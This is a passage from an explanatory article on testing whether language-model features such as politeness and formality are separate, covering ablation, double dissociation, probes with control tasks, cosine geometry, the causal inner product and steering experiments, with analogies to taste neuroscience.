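Researchers can also measure severity directly. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) ablated parts of language models one at a time to see whether comprehension and production suffered differently, and controlled for how far each ablation shifted next-token probabilities. The paper also withdrew two of its own measures, one because a term shared by both scores explained the result.

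Davies argues that even a crossover, or double dissociation, supports separate systems only when they are the best explanation of all the evidence. Shallice gave the example of two people with blind spots. One sees well at 9° from the centre of vision but not at 15°, and the other has the reverse pattern. Their losses form a double dissociation, but the cells responsible belong to one continuous visual field. If politeness and formality were two regions in a continuous range of styles, removing each could also produce a double dissociation. Researchers could check this by testing many styles in between to see whether the losses fall into two groups or change gradually.

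### Double dissociation without modules

In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) obtained a double dissociation by damaging a network that had no separate modules. The network pronounced written words by way of their meanings. Bullinaria (2005) describes it in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*. Letter units fed 10 hidden units, which fed 98 units for features of meaning. Another 10 "clean-up" units corrected errors in the meaning. The network learned 40 words, and the concrete words had more features of meaning than the abstract ones.

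Cutting connections from the letters mainly harmed abstract words. Cutting connections to the clean-up units mainly harmed concrete words, which relied more on those units because their meanings were richer. Two patients with brain damage showed a similar pattern. One could read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete words, while the other could read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete words.

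Both kinds of word used both sets of connections, to different degrees, but someone who saw only these losses might conclude that the network had one module for concrete words and another for abstract words. Removing all the connections from the letters would have shown the overlap, because the network could then not read anything. Restoration would also have shown it, because if researchers cut both sets and put back only the clean-up connections, nothing would carry the letters to the units for meaning, and concrete words would not return. The mouse experiments passed both checks, because mice could still taste sweet after the complete loss of T1R1 and could taste bitter again when only the bitter cells had the enzyme.

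Chance can also produce opposite losses. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, report that random damage to either set of connections in Plaut's network could harm abstract words more or concrete words more. They then built a simpler network with no hidden layer, linking letters directly to meanings. They trained 10 versions, made 10 copies of each and cut between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. When they cut connections from letters to meanings, most copies did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. Cutting connections among the units for meaning disproportionately harmed only concrete words, so the network had developed some division of labour.

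Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, explain apparent double dissociations of this kind as the two tails of a bell curve. If researchers damage one system many times, a few cases will show a much larger loss in one ability, and a few will show a much larger loss in the other. A study that reports only those cases will appear to show two systems.

Network size also matters. Bullinaria found that in small networks a single unit can contribute so much to an output that it acts as a module. Double dissociations that appeared in small networks became single dissociations as the networks grew, and avoiding the problem could take tens or hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units. Bullinaria does not think Plaut's result contradicts this, because the two places Plaut damaged do contribute differently to the two kinds of word. Bullinaria thinks the remaining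 disagreement is about whether to call those places modules.

For the email model, researchers could compare the politeness direction with several hundred random directions whose removal disturbs the model about as much. They should report every result, not only the most striking ones. If removing the politeness direction harms politeness far more than almost any random removal does, and harms formality no more than a typical random removal does, chance is a poor explanation. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater argues that double dissociation can't, as a general principle, reliably reveal structure, and that researchers have to judge each case in light of other evidence.

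### Transistors that matter to one game

Complete removal and repeated trials do not solve every problem. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used neuroscience methods on a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers with 3,510 transistors. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. But for some transistors, removal stopped only one game.

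Two transistors that each stop a different game form a double dissociation, even though no transistor is specific to a game such as Donkey Kong. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two numbers, and one game may happen to need an operation that the others do not. Neither partial damage nor chance can explain the dissociation, because the removals were complete and the simulation gives the same result every time. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading" and doubt that it would carry over to other games.

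Researchers could misread the email model in the same way. Suppose the direction they call politeness actually represents an upcoming request. With the direction removed, the model would stop making requests, so it would write "please" less often, while formality would stay the same. This would look like a loss of politeness.

Jonas and Kording suggest isolating a single function, for example by making the chip repeat one mathematical operation. For emails, researchers could measure politeness where nobody asks for anything, as in apologies, refusals and letters of congratulation. They could also test speeches and conversations. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) took a similar precaution in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* by testing each removal on 46 tasks.

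A swap helps here too, because removing a component shows only that something depends on it, while a successful swap shows that changing its value changes the output in the predicted way. Copying the state of one transistor from Space Invaders into a run of Donkey Kong would presumably not make the screen show Space Invaders. Similarly, a value that represents an upcoming request should not change how polite an apology is.

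### Where the comparison with taste fails

A receptor is a physical part that biologists can identify without deciding how to analyse a recording. T1R3 has a gene, so laboratories that disagreed about umami could still remove the same protein. In a learned model, the method that finds a feature usually also defines it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) lists three methods that represent features as lines through activation space: principal component analysis, sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search. Each uses a different standard to select the lines, so two groups could remove different directions and call both "politeness".

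The outcome of a removal test can depend on this choice. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained networks on 11 tasks and looked for a double dissociation between two of them. One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other was to report which of two stimuli was stronger. Some networks used the softplus function in their units and others used tanh. The researchers scored the results with an index that is higher when each removal harms its own task and spares the other.

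| What the researchers removed | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of single units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Groups of dimensions after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Groups of dimensions after a more general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, removing single units suggests that the two tasks are inseparable, but removing rotated dimensions separates them fairly well. Saha and colleagues conclude that a network can keep two computations apart even when no unit specialises in either.

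But more freedom in choosing the dimensions also makes it easier to find a separation. A rotation preserves angles, so it can't make the earlier "French text" and "cooking" directions, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), perpendicular. A general linear map can, using the weights (1, −0.75) to read only "French text" and (0, 1.25) to read only "cooking". The same method works for any two directions not on the same line. Saha and colleagues therefore limited how unevenly the map could stretch the space, and measured what the removals did to new data. Researchers testing a model should set such limits before they see the results.

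They should also avoid building the separation into the method. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, then subtracted from each direction its overlap with the earlier ones. The resulting directions were nearly perpendicular, and they treated this as a property of the model. But the subtraction is meant to make directions perpendicular, so the angles afterwards are not evidence of separation. Removing features and watching what the model does is a better test.

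*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) describes similar circular reasoning in research on speech. Psychologists used patients' naming errors to define two stages of word production, then used the same errors as the main evidence that the stages are separate. To avoid this when testing whether politeness and formality are separate, researchers can find the directions with one set of emails and test them on another set written by a different person.

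Another difference is that membranes keep the signals of sweet and bitter cells apart, while a language model has no such barriers between features. All its layers add to the same list of numbers, and any later layer can use any direction in it. If researchers remove politeness after layer 10, layer 15 may work it out again from the words of the email and add it back. Two features may also be easy to separate at one layer but entangled at another, so researchers have to repeat the test at other layers before they draw conclusions about the whole model.

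Taste researchers can also ask people whether umami seems like a mixture of other tastes. The four-part test has no equivalent, so it can show that politeness and formality are separate in how the model works, but not that either is basic, meaning that it cannot be reduced to other features.

### What a model makes easier

Researchers who have a model's weights can measure every activation, while recordings from the taste nerves cover only a sample of neurons. They can also run the same email through the same model with and without an ablation, fixing any random choices so that only the ablation differs. Biologists have to compare different mice, or the same mouse at different times.

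Ablation in a trained model also avoids a problem with knockout mice, which may have developed abnormally. Studies of brain damage have to assume that the undamaged parts do not reorganise. A model's weights stay fixed during an ablation, so it can't relearn a lost ability, but its later layers may respond in unusual ways to the altered activation.

Complete access does not guarantee that researchers will understand what they measure. Jonas and Kording could record the state of every transistor in a chip, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per simulated second, and their standard analyses still did not explain how the chip worked. The main benefit of complete access is that controls become easy to run. The repair in mice could not separate sweet from umami, but in a model, researchers can restore politeness alone, then formality alone, at every layer.

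## Does detecting a feature show that it is separate?

Suppose a linear probe distinguishes polite emails from rude ones with 97% accuracy on emails that were not in its training data. This proves that the model's activations contain information that correlates with politeness, but not that the model uses this information when it writes, or that changing politeness would leave formality unchanged. The classifier that Chikazoe and colleagues trained on brain scans had the same limits.

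### Random labels

A probe learns its weights from examples, so some of its success may come from its own training and not from the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested this on ELMo, an early language model. The probes had to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, such as singular noun. For comparison, Hewitt and Liang created a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label and using it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as a past-tense verb. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising each word's label.

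Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units did almost as well on random labels as on real ones, so it could have memorised most of the answers. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real labels is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar.

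Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may simply make the word easier to identify, and knowing the word is often enough to predict its part of speech.

Researchers still use control tasks, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as a baseline for probes. But a probe's score on random labels depends on the model's activations as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels fell substantially when a randomly initialised model replaced the trained one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve these tasks by storing the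 label of every word in the training set and guessing the most common label for new words.

### Concepts that occur together

Testing a probe on random labels does not reveal whether it has found the wrong concept. A politeness probe that has learned to detect formality instead can still do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so it will look selective.

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023), Park, Choe and Veitch give the example of French texts that are mostly about men. A probe trained on such texts to detect French could also learn to respond to male subjects.

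Palit and colleagues found likely cases of this when they traced what contributed to their own probes' scores. They had trained a probe for reasoning by contrasting questions that need several steps with questions about a single fact. One learned feature contributed to the score in 71 of the multi-step questions and none of the single-fact questions. It responded to comparisons such as "formal or casual", so it detected how questions were phrased, not reasoning. In their probe for truthfulness, one of the most informative features responded to the names of cities and countries. Many of the false statements in the training data put a city in the wrong country.

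As with the sodium in MSG, the remedy is to include cases where one feature occurs without the other, though the two can still be somewhat correlated in the data. Mueller and colleagues generated sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject, then made pairs such as positive sentiment and science occur together more often. Their probes recovered the concepts about equally well until the correlation reached 0.5, and worse beyond that. If two concepts always occur together, no method can separate them without further assumptions, but in principle a few examples containing only one of them are enough.

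### Does the model use what the probe finds?

A probe that finds the right concept may still be reading something that the rest of the model does not use. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) describe a test by Elazar and colleagues. The researchers train a linear probe, remove the direction it finds from the activations and measure how much the model's performance changes. If removing this direction hurts performance much more than removing random directions does, this suggests that the model relied on something along it. If performance stays the same, the model may not use the concept, or it may have a second copy that the probe missed.

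Wang and colleagues measured use differently, by calculating how sensitive a model's next-token error is to small changes along the probe's directions and subtracting the same figure for a control task. They did this for 12 concepts, including parts of speech and types of name, at 19 points in the training of two models. The probes usually improved throughout training, but sensitivity often rose to a peak and then fell, and for some concepts it peaked more than once. A probe can therefore still detect a concept easily while the model's error becomes less sensitive to it.

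Palit and colleagues tested whether a probe's score and the next token in Gemma-2-2B depend on the same internal features. They used a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reproduces the output of part of a model as a sum of a few learned features. For each prompt, they traced which features contributed to the probe's score and which contributed to the next token. They then removed the features that mattered only to the probe, only to the next token, or to both.

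| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Probe only | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Output only | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Shared | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

The toxicity results show a double dissociation. Removing the probe-only features cut the score by more than half and never changed the next token, while removing the output-only features did the reverse. The pattern is weaker for truthfulness, where most of the score depended on shared features. In a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, there was no double dissociation for truthfulness, because removing the probe-only features did not change the score.

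Some of this result comes from how Palit and colleagues chose the features. They kept the features that together explained 80% of the effect on each target, then removed those that appeared on only one of the two lists. Features chosen this way should affect one target more than the other. They also looked only one token ahead, and a model could use its information about toxicity later in the text.

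The result is still a good reason not to treat a probe's score as a measure of what the model will do. But it does not show that two concepts are separate, because the comparison was between a concept and the output. Some features contributed to several concepts. For example, features that respond to neutral or factual writing lowered the toxicity score and raised the scores for reasoning or truthfulness.

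### Two directions with a cosine of 0.25

Two concepts can be perfectly readable and still be entangled. Suppose an activation contains only politeness, at strength a, and formality, at strength b:

h = a·u + b·v,

where u and v are directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.25. Reading politeness along its own direction gives

u·h = a + 0.25b,

so a formal email seems slightly more polite than it is. A probe can correct this by using the weights (u − 0.25v)/0.9375. The reading along v is b + 0.25a, and subtracting a quarter of it from a + 0.25b leaves 0.9375a. Dividing by 0.9375 then gives exactly a. The weights (v − 0.25u)/0.9375 give exactly b in the same way. Two linear probes can therefore read both concepts without error, whatever their strengths.

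Now suppose researchers add 4u to make the email more polite. The table shows what happens when a is 2 and b is 1.

| Reading | Before | After adding 4u |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness, corrected weights | 2 | 6 |
| Formality, corrected weights | 1 | 1 |
| Formality, along v | 1.5 | 2.5 |

If a later part of the model reads formality with the corrected weights, the edit does not change its reading. If it reads formality along v, the reading rises by 4 × 0.25 = 1, and the email may become more formal as well as more polite. The activations and the accuracy of the probes are the same in both cases, so whether the concepts are separate depends on how the rest of the model reads them.

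A different edit would not solve this for every reader. Adding the corrected politeness weights leaves the reading along v unchanged, because those weights are perpendicular to v, but it lowers the corrected reading of formality by 0.25 for each unit of politeness added. An edit that changed neither reading of formality would have to be perpendicular to both u and v, so it would not change politeness either.

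Removing a probe's direction can also mislead researchers. If they remove the direction of the corrected politeness weights, the activation in the table becomes 1.5v. The politeness probe then reads 0, as intended, but the corrected reading of formality rises from 1 to 1.5. A model that used only formality, and read it with the corrected weights, would behave differently after the removal, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that it had been using politeness.

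*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) assigns each feature a representation vector, which the model adds to the activation when the feature is present, and a probe vector for reading the feature. The interference from formality when reading politeness is the dot product of politeness's probe vector and formality's representation vector. The angle between the two representation vectors does not appear in this formula.

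Garg and colleagues prove that a model can store many features in almost the same direction and still allow linear probes to read each one accurately. For example, suppose a model represents politeness as (1, 0, 3) and formality as (0, 1, 3). The cosine between these vectors is 0.9, but probes with weights (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) read politeness and formality exactly. Such arrangements require long vectors, because if all the representation and probe vectors have lengths close to 1 and the readings are nearly exact, the features must be nearly perpendicular.

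Long probe vectors also amplify any noise in the activations. For two directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.25, the corrected weights have a length of about 1.03. At a cosine of 0.99, their length is about 7, so a little noise could obscure the feature's value.

### Why a small cosine is weak evidence

If "politeness" and "formality" were two names for the same direction, their cosine should be close to 1. A small cosine is therefore evidence that the directions differ, but it is much weaker evidence that changing one will leave the other unchanged.

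Small cosines are normal in large spaces. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, ignoring the sign. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so two directions with no meaning would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, which is almost perpendicular.

A large edit can also make a small overlap matter. Adding 20 units along a direction whose cosine with v is 0.05 shifts the reading along v by 1, just as adding 4u did in the example.

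The most basic problem is that training does not determine the cosine between two concept directions. After its last layer, a language model scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of its final activation with a vector for that word. Park and colleagues point out that one could multiply all the word vectors by an invertible matrix and make a compensating change to the activations. Every dot product would stay the same, so the model would make the same predictions. But the matrix could move two perpendicular concept directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), to (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), changing their cosine from 0 to 0.6.

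Whether this matters depends on what we mean by a representation. According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), the claim that models represent concepts linearly covers several claims, which differ in the representations they treat as the same. If two versions of a model that make identical predictions count as the same, ordinary cosine similarity is not a property of the model.

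In practice, ordinary cosines often reflect meaning. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* offers the explanation that gradient descent, the usual training method, can favour solutions in which independent concepts are almost perpendicular, even though the training objective does not require it. This is only a tendency, so researchers still have to check each model.

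### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues replaced the ordinary dot product with one that takes account of which concepts can vary independently. They define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" for male and female. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Language and gender are separable because English has "king" and "queen" and French has "roi" and "reine". A change from English to French and a change from English to Russian are not separable, because a word cannot undergo both at once.

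The causal inner product is a dot product that gives 0 for every pair of causally separable concepts. Park and colleagues estimate it as

⟨x, y⟩ = x·(Σ⁻¹y),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, which records how their entries vary together across the vocabulary. They assume that if someone picks a word at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French tells them almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ removes the correlations between entries that would otherwise distort the comparison.

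Suppose u and v are now directions among the word vectors, and the strengths of politeness and formality vary independently from word to word. The causal inner product of u and v is then 0, although their cosine is 0.25. The vector Σ⁻¹u also points along the corrected politeness weights, so adding it raises politeness without changing a reading along v. The causal inner product thus compares the edit for one concept with the way the model reads the other, which is the comparison that matters in Garg and colleagues' formula. It can do this because the model's last step is known to read the final activation through the word vectors.

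Park and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. When they edited the final activation to change male to female, "queen" became more likely relative to "king", but the capitalised "King" did not become more likely relative to "king". Most pairs among 27 concepts had a causal inner product close to 0, and the exceptions usually made sense. For instance, the English to French concept overlapped strongly with the French to German concept, though their ordinary dot product was low.

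*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that the method handles only two-valued concepts that a pair of single-token words can express. Park and colleagues also did not study the middle layers, where later parts of the model may read an activation in many different ways. More seriously, the critique *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the perpendicular directions appear practically everywhere, including where they should not. If so, a causal inner product near 0 is not enough to show that two concepts are separate.

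Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) took this problem into account in *When Language Representations Interact*, which applied the method to four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance languages (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese). They used translations of single words to find a direction for each of the 28 pairs of languages in each of three open models. Directions with no language in common were mostly nearly perpendicular to each other under the causal inner product. They acknowledge that the adjustment for covariance can produce this result by itself in a space with many dimensions, so they concentrated on the exceptions.

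The exceptions followed known relationships between the languages. The direction from Italian to Portuguese partly separated French text from Spanish text, while the direction from male to female did not. Directions that involved German overlapped with the direction for capital letters, probably because German capitalises all its nouns. Random geometry is unlikely to produce overlaps that make this much linguistic sense, so the pattern of exceptions is better evidence about the models than the many values near 0.

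Marinov and colleagues also edited the activations. Adding a language's direction made words in that language more likely, as the theory predicts, but gave only limited control over the text the models generated. The researchers suggest that a safety filter built for English might partly work for a related language and fail for a more distant one.

### Disentanglement and completeness

These comparisons start from named concepts, but with a sparse autoencoder, researchers start from the items in its learned dictionary and check how many concepts each item responds to. Mueller and colleagues measured this with scores called disentanglement and completeness. To compute the scores, they trained classifiers to predict each concept from all the items and recorded how important each item was to each prediction.

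An item's disentanglement is

D = 1 + Σ p log p,

where p is one concept's share of the item's total importance, the sum covers all the concepts, and the base of the logarithm is the number of concepts. D is 1 if the item helps to predict only one concept and 0 if it is equally important to all of them.

D is one minus the breadth-of-tuning index that Wu, Dvoryanchikov and colleagues used for taste neurons. Using the number of concepts as the base of the logarithm has the same effect as the constant K in their formula. For five concepts with shares of 0.9, 0.05, 0.05, 0 and 0, the index is about 0.25, so D is about 0.75.

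The shares for each item must add up to 1 over the concepts. Mueller and colleagues instead scaled their importances to add up to 1 over the items for each concept, so to calculate D from their figures, one has to divide each of an item's importances by the item's total. Suppose an item has an importance of 0.01 for each of five concepts. Without the division, the formula gives 0.86, which makes the item look highly selective. With it, each share is 0.2 and D is 0, which is correct because the item does not distinguish between the concepts.

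Completeness measures the reverse, whether a single item carries all the information about a concept. The formula is the same, except that p is one item's share of the concept's importance, the sum covers all the items, and the base of the logarithm is the number of items. If a concept depends equally on 10 items in a dictionary of 1,000, its completeness is about 0.67.

The sparse autoencoders that Mueller and colleagues tested had high disentanglement, meaning that most features responded to one concept, but low completeness, meaning that each concept was spread over many features. Researchers call this spreading feature splitting. Bitter taste is similarly spread over many receptors that serve no other taste. Low completeness is therefore not evidence that a concept is entangled with others.

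A high disentanglement score is also weaker evidence of separate features than it seems, because it depends on which concepts the researchers test. Mueller and colleagues tested four concepts. An item that responds to both past tense and politeness would look selective if nobody had labelled the sentences for politeness. Erickson made the same criticism of studies that tested taste neurons with only four substances. The score is also based on correlations, and when Mueller and colleagues steered the item that best matched each concept, unrelated concepts often changed too.

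## Can one concept or ability be altered without altering others?

To find out whether changing one feature also changes another, researchers have to make the change and measure what happens. The results fit in a grid, where each row is something the researchers altered and each column is something they measured. In the email example, removing each direction lowered the shares of polite and formal completions by the following numbers of percentage points:

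| Direction removed | Drop in politeness | Drop in formality |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 70 | 2 |
| Formality | 3 | 75 |

If two features have separate channels, only the cells on the diagonal should show large changes. The table of knockout mice is the same kind of grid, and its row for mice without T1R3 shows two losses.

A row shows everything that one alteration changed, and a column shows every alteration that changed one feature. The two can differ. If removing politeness also made the emails shorter, the politeness row would show an unwanted effect even if the politeness column showed none.

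### Swapping the country and keeping the rest

Jing Huang, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published RAVEL, a benchmark for swap tests, in 2024. When a model processes "Paris", its activations contain information about the city's country, language and continent. To test whether one part of the activations represents only the country, a researcher replaces it with the same part from a run on "Tokyo". If it does, the model should place Paris in Japan but still give French as the city's language.

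RAVEL's score is the average of how often the chosen attribute takes its new value and how often the other attributes keep their old ones. Replacing the whole activation would score about half because it would change every other attribute along with the country, and replacing nothing would score about the same because the country would not change. A version of distributed alignment search that trained on both requirements at once did best in the original tests. Mueller and colleagues note that benchmarks of this kind generally favour methods that learn from labelled examples, such as probes, over sparse autoencoders.

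An unwanted change isn't always a sign of entanglement. If the swap changes Paris's country to Japan and the model then also places Paris in Asia, the second change may just be a correct inference from the first.

Later tests changed one part of a question and kept the rest, and their success rates depended heavily on the kind of question. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B short prompts, such as one asking for the capital of China. They used sparse autoencoders to find the most active dictionary items in each layer. They then linked items in neighbouring layers whose activations rose and fell together, and discarded items active in more than 1% of ordinary text. This left small groups of items, some of which seemed to represent a concept, such as China, and others a relation, such as "capital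 of".

The researchers then asked the model which language people speak in China, but set the China items to zero and strengthened the Nigeria items. The model answered "English", Nigeria's official language, with a probability of 71%. This answer tests both whether the country changed and whether the model kept answering a question about language, since it might otherwise have named Nigeria's capital or currency.

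| What the researchers changed | Country facts | Translations | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept only, such as China to Nigeria | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation only, such as language to capital | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

Each verb question asked for a verb's synonym, antonym, past tense, capitalised form or first letter. When Deng and colleagues tried to change the question but keep the verb, they succeeded 81% of the time if the new question asked for the first letter, but never if it asked for a synonym, an antonym or the past tense. They suggest that verbs and translations may involve more complex operations than a single group of items can capture.

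The high figures for countries call for some caution because the researchers tuned how much to strengthen each group, so this was partly steering and not a pure swap. They also chose the country groups by checking that removing them changed the model's answers in a sensible way. However, they tested the groups on questions worded differently from the prompts used to find them, which supports the result.

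*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes a swap that used only activations from real runs. The researchers gave Gemma-2-27B, a larger model from the same family, lists such as "Toronto, Ottawa. Sydney, Canberra", followed by another city. To continue the list, the model has to infer the city's country, which isn't in the prompt, and give its capital. Other lists paired universities with their countries' telephone codes.

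The researchers ran the model on a university list and copied the output of one pair of attention heads into a run on a city list. An attention head is a part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. If these heads carry only the country, the model should give the capital of the university's country, not its telephone code. In one experiment, that capital became the model's top answer more than 40% of the time and reached the top ten at least 73% of the time. Without the swap, it typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands.

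The heads therefore carry information about the country but not about the type of answer, though the many failures suggest that other parts of the model carry information about the country too. The researchers found only a weaker, noisier version of the same mechanism in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, which was much less accurate on these lists.

### Steering four concepts

These swaps involved two features at a time. Mueller and colleagues filled in a larger grid. They wrote a grammar that generates sentences with four labelled concepts:

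- voice: active or passive
- tense: past or present
- sentiment: positive, neutral or negative
- subject: science, news, fantasy or other

The researchers generated 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing. The sentences vary in voice, tense, sentiment and topic, and these four concepts have 11 possible values in total. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present tense, positive and about science. The researchers used two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M, which has only 70 million parameters.

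They compared several kinds of sparse autoencoder, which differ in how they keep most dictionary items inactive. A ReLU autoencoder penalizes the total activation of its items, and a Top-K autoencoder keeps only a fixed number of the strongest items. A shift autoencoder learns from the differences between pairs of sentences.

Their disentanglement scores had suggested that most items track one concept but each concept is spread over many items. To find out how many, they trained probes that could use only a limited number of items. For most kinds of autoencoder, the probes improved little beyond about ten items, but for ReLU autoencoders they were still improving at 50.

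From these results, the researchers expected that steering one item might do too little to its own concept but would leave the others alone. For each value, such as "positive", they chose the item whose activation correlated most strongly with it. They set this item to five times its highest activation in the training data and let the model carry on. A probe on the last layer then measured how the log odds of every value had changed. (If a value has probability p, its log odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p).)

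Steering usually strengthened the intended value, but it also changed many unrelated ones. The researchers gave each row of the grid a selectivity score, the size of the intended change divided by the total size of the changes in unrelated values. An independence score does the same for each column. Both scores leave out other values of the same concept, because a sentence that becomes more positive has to become less negative or less neutral.

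| Autoencoder | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Gemma | Independence, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Shift | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

The table gives averages for autoencoders trained on data in which science and positive sentiment had a correlation of only 0.1. At a selectivity of 1, the unrelated changes add up to as much as the intended one, so every average in the table shows more unintended than intended change.

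The changes are more selective than the scores make them look, because the total covers seven to nine unrelated values. With eight of them, a selectivity of 0.84 means that the average unrelated change is about 15% of the intended one, and a selectivity of 0.25 means that it is about half. Some items scored much higher than the average, and the best reached 1.29.

Correlations in the training data do not explain the side effects. When the researchers raised the correlation between science and positive sentiment to 0.9, the Top-K autoencoder's average selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53 in Pythia but rose from 0.45 to 0.67 in Gemma. The probe was not confusing the concepts either, since the part of it that detects one concept predicted another no better than chance.

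Mueller and colleagues could also have steered the wrong items. Arad and colleagues had found that the items that detect a concept in the input are almost entirely different from those that control it in the output. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the items that had the largest estimated effect on the model's last layer. Steering these items produced much larger changes, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower.

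The strength of the steering may matter more. Five times the highest activation in the training data is far outside the model's normal range, and swapping in values that occur naturally might have had fewer side effects.

### Non-interaction is not selectivity

Steering one item could affect several concepts because the items interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the activation of another. Mueller and colleagues tested this by steering two items separately, adding up their effects, and comparing the sum with the effect of steering both together. They used five strengths, from a tenth of the highest activation to five times it. The sum predicted the joint effect with an R² (the share of the variation explained) between 0.98 and 1.00. The items therefore barely interacted, but steering one still changed concepts that belonged to others.

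The earlier example of two directions with a cosine of 0.25 shows how this can happen. Let u be the politeness direction and v the formality direction, and suppose the rest of the model reads each feature along its own direction.

| Edit | Change in politeness | Change in formality |
|---|---|---|
| Add 4u | +4 | +1 |
| Add 4v | +1 | +4 |
| Add both | +5 | +5 |

The last row is exactly the sum of the other two, so the edits do not interact. But neither edit is selective, because each changes both features.

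MSG makes soup saltier as well as more savoury because it contains sodium. It is therefore not selective, even if its saltiness adds to that of table salt and the two do not interact. IMP, by contrast, interacts strongly with glutamate but strengthens only the umami taste.

Non-interaction still lets researchers predict side effects and sometimes cancel them. For example, adding 4u − v raises politeness by 3.75 and leaves formality unchanged. The cancellation works only if the model reads formality along v. In any part of the model that used the corrected weights instead, the formality reading would fall by 1.

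Mueller and colleagues conclude that researchers can't establish independence by showing that two mechanisms use different parts of a model or do not interact.

### Altering the neurons for one ability

Han and colleagues looked for separation between whole abilities by both counting shared neurons and altering them. They chose 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each domain corresponds to a different network in the human brain, although many of the tasks have not been tested on people in a brain scanner. They used six open models with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters.

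Each task consists of pairs of similar inputs with different correct answers. For example, "The keys on the table" takes "are", while "The key on the table" takes "is". The researchers scored every neuron on each task by multiplying the difference between its activations on the two inputs by how sensitive the model's answer was to that neuron. A neuron scores close to zero if it responds to plurals but has no influence on the verb. For each task, they selected the top 0.1% of neurons, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

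On average, pairs of tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons, and pairs in different domains shared 3.0%. To test whether this overlap mattered, the researchers altered the neurons for one task while the model did another, which gave 46 × 45 = 2,070 combinations for the 46 tasks. They gave the neurons the activations they would have had on the other input in the pair, rather than setting them to zero. For instance, if the model was answering "The keys on the table", the chosen neurons had the activations that "The key on the table" would have produced.

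The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Domain | Its neurons altered: its own other tasks | Its neurons altered: other domains | Other domains' neurons altered: its tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

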